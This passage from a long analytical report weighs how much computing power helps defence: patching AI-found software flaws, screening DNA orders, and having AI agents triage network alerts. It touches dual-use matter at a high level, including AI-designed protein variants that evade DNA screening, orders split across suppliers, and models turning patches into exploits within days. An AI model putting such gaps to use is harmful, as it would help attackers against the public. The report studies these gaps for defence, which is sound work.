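| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | maintainers' time |
| Patched | 629 | maintainers' time |
| Patch installed by users | not counted | administrators' time |

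Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. The six outside firms had checked only 17% of the possible flaws. Anthropic has started to skip this step, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check.

The next delay comes when maintainers write the repairs. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and maintainers had patched 97, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Since then, Anthropic has reported about 21 more a day and maintainers have patched about three a day. At that pace, patching the 4,458 reported vulnerabilities still unpatched would take nearly four years (own arithmetic), although some of the reports are probably mistaken and need no patch.

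The patch count is disputed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, compared with 629 on its summary page. Anthropic withholds the details of a finding until the maintainers have had time to respond, which might explain part of the difference. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the list, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already written in May, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that something about the figures seemed fishy and that Anthropic should release the details.

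The confirmation rate, 94% of reviewed findings, makes the reports look more useful than they are. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic explains that the rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of its findings. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high severity or critical, while maintainers called 51.3% so. Maintainers who trust Claude's ratings therefore have no good way to decide what to repair first.

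### How much work are the repairs?

Mozilla repaired flaws much faster than the open-source maintainers in Project Glasswing. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla says more than 100 people contributed code, while others reviewed and tested patches and managed releases. It had a paid security team and could drop other work, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Holley said some executives at large technology companies expect to reassign thousands of engineers for months to do the same for their products.

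Mozilla's figures allow a rough estimate of the repair work for a billion lines of code (own arithmetic). Mythos Preview found about 9 flaws per million lines of Firefox, and OpenAI's model built exploits for about 24 flaws per million lines of the kernel. At those rates, a single audit of a billion lines could find 9,000 to 24,000 flaws. The 423 fixes in April come to about four per contributor. If one person can fix four flaws a month, the repairs would take 2,250 to 6,000 person-months. At $15,000 a month, they would cost $34 million to $90 million, roughly as much as the search.

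The estimate is probably too low, because Mozilla's engineers already knew the code they were repairing and few projects are as well organized. But a government that could afford the search could also afford the repairs. It would be harder to find people who know each program well enough to change it safely. Ten times as much compute would let defenders search ten times as much code within a week, but it can't supply ten times as many maintainers for a project like curl.

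More searching can slow repairs down. Asking a model for a flaw takes much less effort than checking its answer, and maintainers do the checking. Since October Anthropic has offered maintainers a tool that scans their code, but they must sort through the results themselves. Garrity says this shifts the burden onto the people Project Glasswing was supposed to help. Direct reports may still be worth it for projects with enough staff, and some of these projects have asked Anthropic to send everything it finds.

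### Why do repairs take so long to reach users?

Software companies are now releasing far more repairs. Microsoft fixed around 100 vulnerabilities a month in 2025. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400 at once, and by mid-November its total for the year had passed 5,100. Hackaday notes that Microsoft credits AI for the volume, and that administrators have to test and install all the fixes. Oracle now releases security patches monthly instead of every three months.

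Administrators have good reason to test updates before installing them. Microsoft's April update for Windows Server often failed on the newest version and could make domain controllers, the machines that manage a company's logins, restart repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). A hospital that installs every update immediately risks shutting down its own systems.

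The time this takes varies greatly. Jennifer Roberts of the US health research agency ARPA-H said that patching a vulnerability takes an average of 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Browsers update much faster. In October someone discovered that eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites, had created eight secret keys that anyone could guess. Google blocked the affected certificates in Chrome within two hours of the report, and Mozilla blocked them in Firefox in under three. Both companies can send changes straight to users' browsers. Hackaday expects the real problem to be other software that relies on the certificates.

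Some repairs take much more than accepting an update. A flaw that the research firm Calif published in November affects Java, which many company servers run on. The fix was ready the same afternoon, but Hackaday explains that administrators have to replace Java everywhere it is installed, including inside every packaged application, and that the usual scanning tools won't find all the copies. AI agents could help by searching a company's machines for old copies, and extra compute speeds up that kind of work.

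Administrators could save a lot of effort by installing only the repairs that matter. By mid-November, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities that received a CVE number in 2026, or about one in 500, were on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. But a flaw is added to the list only after attackers have used it, so administrators who wait for the list will be too late for some flaws. The information that could help them decide earlier is also getting worse. The US standards agency NIST used to add details to every new CVE record, but in spring 2026 it announced that it would give priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and those in critical or government software.

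### How fast can attackers turn a patch into an exploit?

Software makers usually keep the details of a flaw private for about 45 days after a patch is available, according to Anthropic. This delay helps only if attackers can't work out the details from the patch.

Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox suggests that attackers can often turn a patch into a working attack within two days. Mozilla had already found that GLM-5.3 could exploit some of the flaws that stronger models had discovered and Mozilla had then fixed, according to Antipov's *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026). Google has also found at least one operation by criminals or spies that turns a newly released patch into a working attack with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

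The effect depends on how quickly people install patches. Suppose that a fixed share of the remaining machines receives the patch each day, so that the number of unpatched machines falls exponentially. If the average delay is T days and the attacker needs d days to build the exploit, the share still unpatched when the exploit is ready is e^(−d/T) (own arithmetic):

| Average time to install | Unpatched if the exploit takes 30 days | Unpatched if the exploit takes 2 days |
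|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1% | 75% |
| 75 days | 67% | 97% |
| 491 days | 94% | 99.6% |

Faster exploits hardly affect the hospitals in the last row, which were already exposed. Careful organizations that install patches within a week lose the most, because patching that quickly used to protect them and no longer does. To get back to 1%, they would have to cut their average delay to about 11 hours.

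Mozilla has responded by shortening the time between writing a repair and releasing it. It now updates Firefox every week, twice as often as before. It has also gone back to keeping some tests secret until the release, since a test for an old bug also shows how to trigger it. But a browser needs several days of trials before release, and users don't always install updates immediately. OpenSSH's maintainers have also decided to release repairs more often instead of saving them up.

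An audit can therefore harm people who are slow to install repairs. Suppose it finds a flaw that no attacker would have found for years. Once the developers publish the repair, any attacker with a good enough model can exploit the flaw on machines that haven't installed it, and those machines would have been safer without the audit. This objection is weaker if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway, and the overlap that OpenSSH's maintainers describe suggests that they sometimes would. But for a hospital that takes 491 days to install repairs, the flaws an audit finds this year could well be more dangerous than the ones it misses.

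### What about devices that nobody can update?

Some machines will never receive a repair because the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the model, or because the owner has forgotten that the device exists. Help Net Security's November roundup includes an interview with the head of Deutsche Telekom's connected-devices business about securing devices that run for 20 years. In the same week, the security company SonicWall told customers to immediately stop using its sixth-generation firewalls between their networks and the internet, and to replace them.

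An audit can show that such a device should be unplugged, but can't repair it. Replacing it costs money and takes someone's time, and more compute can't physically install a new firewall. The manufacturer can sometimes help by supporting old products for longer. Microsoft has extended free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027, which Hackaday thinks is probably the only way to avoid a widespread disaster, given how quickly attackers now exploit flaws.

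### Can AI do the repairs as well?

If models can find flaws, they can presumably also fix them, so more compute would speed up the slow stages too. Results so far are promising but mixed. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems took an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch. OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes along with the 81 flaws it reported.

The difficulty is knowing whether a patch is right. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents proof of each planted flaw and asked them to repair it. One agent produced patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them, along with 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches prevented the crash without fixing its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a set number of rounds. Others changed what the program did, such as one that made an image library draw the wrong colors at the edges.

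Among the competing systems, Team Atlanta's patches were correct 84% of the time, but two other teams' patches were each correct less than a third of the time. The agents in the experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so current models are probably much better. Running the agents cost $341 in total, while checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks. A better model would produce fewer wrong patches, but someone would still have to check them until errors were rare enough to trust the model.

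Canonical, which makes the Linux system Ubuntu, avoids part of this delay by letting paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This makes sense for customers who worry more about attackers than faulty updates. But it leaves the testing to customers, who are already short of time.

AI could also remove the need to find each flaw separately by rewriting software in safer languages. Many of the most serious flaws come from languages such as C and C++, which let a program write to memory it shouldn't touch. Rust prevents most of these mistakes. In April Mozilla wrote that it still couldn't halt its other work to rewrite decades of C++ code, and that Rust would prevent only certain kinds of flaws.

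Models should make this cheaper. Rewriting all 30 million lines of Firefox would produce about 300 million tokens, which would cost $7,500 at Opus 4.6's output price. Even if testing and correction took a thousand times as many tokens, the cost would be about $7.5 million. But a programmer reviewing 1,000 lines a day would need 30,000 working days, more than a century, to check the result (own arithmetic). None of the audits above attempted a rewrite on that scale. Automatic tests could replace much of the human review, but the rejected patches had passed automatic tests.

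Mozilla has had more success with smaller changes to Firefox's design. In recent years researchers had found several ways to escape the browser's sandbox, which confines a web page to its own part of the computer, by tampering with the templates that JavaScript objects inherit from. Mozilla made the templates unchangeable by default instead of repairing these flaws one at a time. It later found in the logs of its AI search that the models had tried this type of attack many times and failed every time. A change like this works before anyone finds the next flaw, and it also protects users who have installed it against models that don't exist yet.

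## Does screening DNA orders need much compute?

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to get the DNA from somewhere, and a company that makes DNA can refuse a suspicious order before anything dangerous exists. This protects people earlier than a software audit, which helps only after someone has repaired the flaws and installed the repairs. Laboratories around the world order a great deal of DNA, but a few ordinary servers could compare every order with a list of dangerous sequences.

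### How does a company check an order?

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A customer sends a company a text file of these letters, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Companies that screen their orders check both the sequence and the customer.

Software first compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. *More Than Just A, T, C, and G*, an explainer on an online forum, describes how common tools cut an order into sections of about 30 to 50 letters and look for each one in a database. If the sections are too short, harmless DNA matches by chance. Only about a million ten-letter sequences are possible, so an ordinary gene will share some with almost any virus. With 30 letters there are about a billion billion possible sequences,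 so a chance match is very unlikely (own arithmetic).

A match doesn't prove that an order is dangerous. Harmless organisms share some genes with dangerous ones, and a laboratory developing a flu vaccine needs flu DNA. At many companies a person therefore reviews the matches. These companies also check who is buying. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a guidance page from the US health department, recommends that companies verify everyone who will receive a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer. Some companies ask the customer's biosafety authority whether the customer may work with the organism. The company then fills, delays or refuses the order.

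### What does the matching cost?

The best compute figures are for SecureDNA, a free screening system that Baum, Berlips and colleagues designed and tested in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024). The DNA synthesis company's computer turns each section of an order into a scrambled code, with the help of separate servers that never see the DNA. The system then checks the code against a database of hazardous sequences scrambled in the same way. Looking up an exact match takes about the same time however long the list is. Older tools, which look for approximate matches, get slower as their databases grow and also flag many unrelated genes.

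| What the computers handle | Letters of DNA per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA's early prototype | 10 billion | about $8,000 a year |
| One very large company's side of the work | 300 billion | about $4,000 a year in the cloud |
| Servers for the whole world's orders | several trillion | $50,000, paid once |

Baum and colleagues expected the servers in the last row to be able to screen all global DNA synthesis for at least five years. They also found that a $50 computer is fast enough to do the screening for a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's laboratory.

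Matching costs about 3 cents per million letters, counting both the company's costs and the servers, and assuming the servers are replaced every year. DNA cost over $10 per letter in 2002, when scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, so a gene of 1,000 letters costs perhaps $10, and checking it costs about a three-hundred-thousandth of that (own arithmetic). The matching estimates are the developers' own and leave out the salaries of whoever maintains the system, but even if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred, checking would cost a tiny fraction of the gene's price. The servers for the whole world's DNA orders would cost half of what Epoch AI's researchers spent on their failed attack on Chrome.

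Human reviewers cost much more than the computing. Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. It flagged 0.91% of them and would have refused 0.41%. The researchers checked the flagged sequences by hand and found that each came from a pathogen closely related to the hazard it had matched. They estimate that the system would refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide at first pass.

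The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers another free tool, described in *Common Mechanism*. In tests before its 2024 release, IBBIS found that the tool wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of real synthetic biology designs.

Suppose a company receives 250,000 orders a year and flags 1% of them, and each flagged order takes a reviewer half an hour at $60 an hour. The reviews cost $75,000 a year. If the orders average about 450 letters, as in SecureDNA's test, the matching costs less than $5 (own arithmetic, with invented figures for the reviews). Companies that don't screen are probably saving the cost of the reviews. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost of screening modest, but says that some companies skip it to save money, including a few in the US and many elsewhere.

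Some of the human work could be eliminated with little extra computing. SecureDNA lets a laboratory's biosafety officer approve a list of organisms in advance. A researcher then proves their identity with a hardware key that costs $20 to $30, and the system accepts their orders for anything on the list.

Matching DNA orders against known dangerous sequences doesn't improve with more compute, because checking the same order twice gives the same answer. A country with a thousand times more compute than its rivals couldn't match orders any better than a country with a few desktop computers.

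### Would better AI catch more?

Checking DNA orders against a list of known sequences can miss dangerous orders if AI can design proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. Most genes that laboratories order are instructions for making proteins, so a company that doesn't recognize the gene won't notice the toxin.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used publicly available AI design software to produce variants of proteins of concern, then ran them through screening tools that DNA companies use. The tools couldn't detect the variants reliably, and thousands got through, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. The team then wrote updates that greatly improved the tools' detection of the variants most likely to work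 like the original protein.

The experiment took place entirely on computers. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the researchers didn't show that any of the designs would be dangerous, so nobody knows how many of the undetected variants would have been real threats. The study is better evidence that screening software can fall behind design software than that an attacker could have used the gap.

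The screening companies also reacted encouragingly fast, shipping their fixes before the paper appeared. There are only a few screening tools, so a few teams could close most of the gap, whereas a repair to Java has to reach every server that runs it. But someone has to keep paying for the updates and make sure suppliers install them.

Running the old tools on more machines wouldn't have helped, because the tools compared the variants correctly but still didn't flag them. The defenders needed better software and an earlier start than attackers, and the volume claim doesn't cover either need.

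### Screening by predicted function

The next step would be for software to predict what a protein does and flag dangerous functions, even if the sequence resembles nothing on the list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote in early October that a US federal standard would switch on 13 October from judging sequences by how closely they resemble listed hazards to judging them by what they do. The government had promised guidance on how to apply the standard, but hadn't issued any.

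Predicting function takes much more compute than matching. Suppose one prediction takes a minute on a graphics chip that rents for $2 an hour, so it costs about 3 cents. At 450 letters per order, a company that makes 300 billion letters of DNA a year has nearly 700 million sequences to check. Checking them all would cost about $22 million, over 5,000 times as much as matching, but less than 1% of what customers pay at a cent per letter. The company could also skip sequences that public databases list as harmless. If that left only 5% to check, the cost would fall to about $1 million (own arithmetic, with an invented time and price).

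Using a model to judge whether unfamiliar proteins are dangerous is the one part of DNA screening that could use a lot of compute, and it might use even more if longer runs improved the model's judgments. There is little evidence of how accurate those judgments would be. One expert told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, that predicting which future synthetic proteins might be dangerous remains a significant challenge.

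It is hard to measure how often a model misses new toxins, because the test requires some new toxins and the only sure way to find out whether a design is toxic is to make it. Few laboratories should be doing that, and more compute can't replace the experiment. False alarms would also be a burden. Almost all orders are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms would take up all of the reviewers' time.

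Better methods can sometimes help more than larger models. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel wrote an algorithm that judges all the pieces of an order together, because a tool that checks each piece separately can miss a dangerous sequence that the customer has split up. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that the algorithm caught every disguised sequence in the researchers' own test set with no false alarms. A company could use it only on the orders it receives.

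### Why one supplier can matter more than accuracy

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade association, agree to follow a common screening protocol. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that the members make 80% of the world's synthetic DNA. Some other companies also screen, but no company is required to.

Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and each of them catches 90% of dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of getting the DNA (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of those.

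| Suppliers that screen | Dangerous orders they catch | Success if the attacker picks at random | Success if the attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 28% | 100% |
| 80% | 99% | 21% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 14.5% | 100% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | no such supplier |

DNA screening is another case of weakest-link protection. Perfect software at the companies that already screen would lower the first attacker's chances by 8 percentage points and wouldn't affect the second attacker's. Getting the remaining suppliers to use software that misses one dangerous order in ten would lower the first attacker's chances by 18 points and leave the second attacker no better off than the first.

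The two attackers differ in what information they have. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to pass realistic tests. They also want policies and public statements to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. That would keep attackers in the table's third column, but depending on this permanently seems risky, since an attacker could ask around.

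Repeated attempts are riskier for an attacker ordering DNA than for one attacking software. On AISI's simulated network, a failed attempt used up some of the attacker's tokens. A company that refuses a DNA order has the customer's name and address and can report them to the police, so catching 90% of dangerous orders is more useful than it looks, as long as every supplier screens.

The price of software doesn't prevent full coverage. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, lists several free screening tools. A rich government could easily pay for matching every DNA order in the world, but it would still have to persuade or compel suppliers to use the results, hire reviewers and turn away customers.

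### What the rules require

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening DNA orders. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. These suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the standards agency NIST, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

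Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that sells to both groups may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could do that.

The policy also tries to control benchtop synthesizers, which let customers make DNA themselves without a supplier checking each order. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, describes screening the buyers of these machines as one of several layers of control. But many laboratories already own older machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy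 these back or exchange them but doesn't require it, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting.

In the same article, Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for all its new work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped develop SecureDNA, expected the policy to make misuse harder, but worried that an attacker could split an order among several suppliers so that none sees all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that scientists can also alter DNA without having it synthesized from scratch.

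Even catching divided orders, the only one of these problems that seems computational, is difficult mostly for organizational reasons. Comparing orders from different companies would take little more computing than SecureDNA does already. But the companies would have to share information about their customers' orders, which may contain trade secrets, and any company that didn't take part would leave a gap.

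US rules don't apply abroad, either. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, and argues that the two governments should include screening in their talks on AI because it requires little of either side. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies might adopt American standards without a treaty to keep selling to the American market. The UK, the European Union and New Zealand have started their own screening efforts.

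### Why can't defenders raise the threshold in biology?

Software defenders can release an update that stops a working attack, as Mozilla did with GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. But a pathogen that can infect people today will still be able to infect them next year, unless they have had the disease or a vaccine in the meantime. A person or model that learns to make it doesn't have to keep up with the defenders, so the claim that an attack needs only a fixed capability describes biology better than software.

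The threshold isn't completely fixed. A vaccination campaign raises it for one disease, and it can fall if people stop getting vaccinated. Equipment is also getting cheaper, and skill is getting easier to acquire. Baum and colleagues estimate that the number of people who can assemble a virus from synthetic DNA has grown from dozens to many thousands since 2002. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, which infect bacteria and could lead to new treatments. Design is therefore becoming easier for both good and bad purposes, while human bodies stay about as vulnerable as before.

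A vaccine is the closest biological equivalent to a software patch, and most of the time it takes has little to do with computing. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Moderna finalized its vaccine design within days. Laboratory work, trials on tens of thousands of people and manufacturing took up the rest of the year. In December, about eleven months after the genome was published, Britain authorized the first vaccine to have completed large trials. If design took a week, a computer that did it instantly would have saved about 2% of those eleven months (own arithmetic). Getting doses to most of the world then took much longer.

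AI can speed up some of the other stages. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein. The cost of the ingredients fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. This took six rounds of experiments, and people still had to keep the laboratory running. Clinical trials are harder to shorten because doctors have to wait to see whether volunteers fall ill or suffer side effects.

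Outbreak detection has similar limits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* describes a *Wired* report on Radical Numerics, a startup that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. A model that runs offline doesn't need a data center, but a doctor or inspector still has to take a sample from the right patient or place, and a laboratory has to read its DNA.

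A country with a compute lead could try to use the time before a capability spreads to design candidate vaccines for every family of viruses that infects people, which would be a large computing job. The candidates would still need trials, factories and money, probably for years before anyone knew whether they were needed. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccine development and hospital preparedness whether or not the next pandemic is natural, and calls DNA screening only one of many tools.

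### Does a design make an attack?

Making a pathogen takes practical skill, though the argument so far has assumed that the right design and DNA are enough. People learn that skill through hands-on work, so a chatbot may not be able to teach it, however much compute it uses.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and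 OpenAI, with their safety filters off, and the others to use only the internet.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three main tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row is well within what chance would produce. The second could also be chance, though participants with AI finished that task about six days sooner on average. They also got further on almost every intermediate step the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

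The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the main tasks, but far fewer people in both groups did. At the observed success rates, a trial of this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some participants hardly used the models, and the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, which would cost at most $35 at Opus 4.6's prices (own arithmetic). People who used more tokens weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Money for inference didn't limit anyone, so a larger budget wouldn't have helped these novices.

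A better model might have helped. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND analyzed the participants' chats and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Wrong advice was therefore an obstacle along with missing hands-on skill, and newer models are likely to reduce it. The models in the trial were from mid-2025, and much better ones have appeared since. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 because tests before release couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

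The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants did separate tasks rather than a complete project, and they had a working laboratory, trained safety staff, and a stock of materials that included the DNA they needed. An attacker without those things would have to set up a laboratory unnoticed and order the DNA from a company that might screen it.

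## Does watching every network need much compute?

A computer network produces new activity to check every second, whereas a DNA company checks each order only once. Monitoring is also the protection left when the others have failed. A hospital that takes 491 days to install a patch has to rely on noticing anyone who uses the flaw in the meantime.

### From logs to a response

Computers log much of what happens on them, including events such as logins, opened files and connections to other machines. Monitoring software checks these events and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two methods. Signature detection looks for patterns that experts already know to be malicious. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine, so it can catch new kinds of attack.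 But it takes more computing, and an attacker can gradually train it to treat their behavior as normal.

Analysts in a security operations center then investigate the alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's center. For a typical alert, an analyst checked whether an outside address had a bad reputation, searched the logs for the machine that had contacted it, and looked up who owned that machine. Much of a shift went into copying details from one browser tab to another. If an alert is real, someone has to respond, perhaps by disabling an account or disconnecting a computer.

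### What would it cost to read everything?

Suppose a large company produces a billion log events a day at 200 tokens each, or 200 billion tokens a day. A cheap model at $0.10 per million tokens could read them for $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. A stronger model at $4 per million would cost $800,000 a day, or $292 million a year (own arithmetic, with an invented volume). The highest estimate for a close audit of a billion lines of code was $430 million. Monitoring one company with the stronger model could cost most of that every year, so the cost of this kind of defense grows with volume more clearly than the cost of software audits or DNA screening.

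Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that networks usually have too many machines and programs for security teams to observe them all, and that teams discard potentially useful data to avoid overwhelming their analysts. Some of that data could reveal an intruder, so teams with more compute might catch attacks they now miss.

But reading every event once isn't enough, because many attacks consist of steps that look harmless separately. To connect events from different parts of the day, a model with a budget of one million tokens per attempt could read two batches of 2,500 events together. A day's logs contain 400,000 such batches, so reading every pair would take about 80 billion attempts (own arithmetic). Nobody has enough compute for that, so some method has to select which events the model reads together.

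### What does a cheap filter save?

Security teams reduce the work with a cascade, in which a filter that uses little compute examines everything and passes a small remainder to a system that uses more. The idea is much older than language models. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides (Beznosov, 2012), describes a system called Bro that received a copy of all the traffic on a network link. A simple packet filter removed most of it, and Bro analyzed the rest.

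Suppose the company's filter passes on one event in 10,000, which leaves 100,000 alerts a day. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how many tokens AI agents use to investigate an alert. The simplest agent used about 5,000 and the most elaborate about 33,000. With the simplest agent, the daily bill looks like this (own arithmetic):

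| Approach | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Strong model reads every event | $800,000 |
| Cheap model reads every event, strong model investigates the alerts | about $22,000 |
| Fixed rules check every event, strong model investigates the alerts | about $2,000, plus ordinary computing |

The cascade with fixed rules costs about 1/400 as much as having the strong model read everything. The cascade would cost about $13,000 even with the most elaborate agent.

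But the strong model investigates only what the filter passes on. If the filter raises an alert for 70% of attacks, even a perfect model misses the other 30%. An attack usually leaves many events, so the filter has several chances to catch it, but these may all fail for the same reason. For example, an intruder with a stolen password can look like an ordinary employee at every step. Once the strong model investigates well, extra compute is therefore more useful in the filter, where it lets a model examine events that only fixed rules checked before.

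### Why are false alarms such a problem?

Suppose that 10 of the company's billion daily events are malicious and that the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That may sound accurate, but it produces a million false alarms a day. Even if the filter flags all 10 malicious events, a team that can check 1,000 alarms, picked at random, will probably find none of them (own arithmetic):

| Harmless events the filter flags | False alarms per day | Malicious events the team can expect to find |
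|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 9.9 |

This team would benefit greatly from judging each event more accurately, but not from reading more events. Covering only half the events would have halved both the filter's false alarms and the number of malicious events it flagged, so each alarm the team checked would have been just as likely to be real.

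Axelsson made the same argument with a much smaller network, which produced a million log records a day. He grouped these into 100,000 events, two of which were intrusions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of alarms would be real. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the system would have to catch both intrusions and raise no more than one false alarm a day. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more data without a matching rise in intrusions.

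Too many false alarms can also make people ignore real ones. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI alert handling, gives the example of the retailer Target, whose security product raised alerts about a break-in, but the alerts got lost among many others.

With AI agents, a team can check more alarms. Investigating all million alarms in the example with the strong model would cost $20,000 a day at 5,000 tokens per alarm. That money would be wasted if the agents dismissed the real attacks or sent the team too many harmless events.

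### How well do AI agents investigate alerts?

Agents do well when someone else has gathered the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 98% of the alerts in one set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96%, although Sonnet scored 89% on a second set of 35 alerts. Tsegai and colleagues point out that this test supplied a selected recording of network traffic with each alert. An analyst normally has to decide what to look for.

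In their own test, Tsegai and colleagues gave agents 1,247 alerts from a simulated company and let them search its logs. The alerts covered four days, during which an attacker scanned the company's web server and tried to gain more control. Five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, dismissed between 40% and 70% of the alerts that the attack caused. The simplest design did best, while the most elaborate used over six times as many tokens and had the worst overall score.

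The agents often dismissed an alert because a search had returned nothing, though an empty search may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. One design dismissed 99% of the attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30% when it found some. Having an agent review its own work didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions and reversed 132 right ones.

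Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It scored almost as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, as with GPT-4.1, so the improvement came mostly from organizing the work differently, which doesn't require a frontier model.

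The test was easier in one respect than most real networks, because two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have passed on every alert from those two rules and caught 98% of the attack alerts, slightly more than AIDA caught (own arithmetic). The high miss rates may overstate the danger, since all 225 alerts came from one attack. Even the worst design passed on 67 of them, so an analyst would probably have noticed the intruder.

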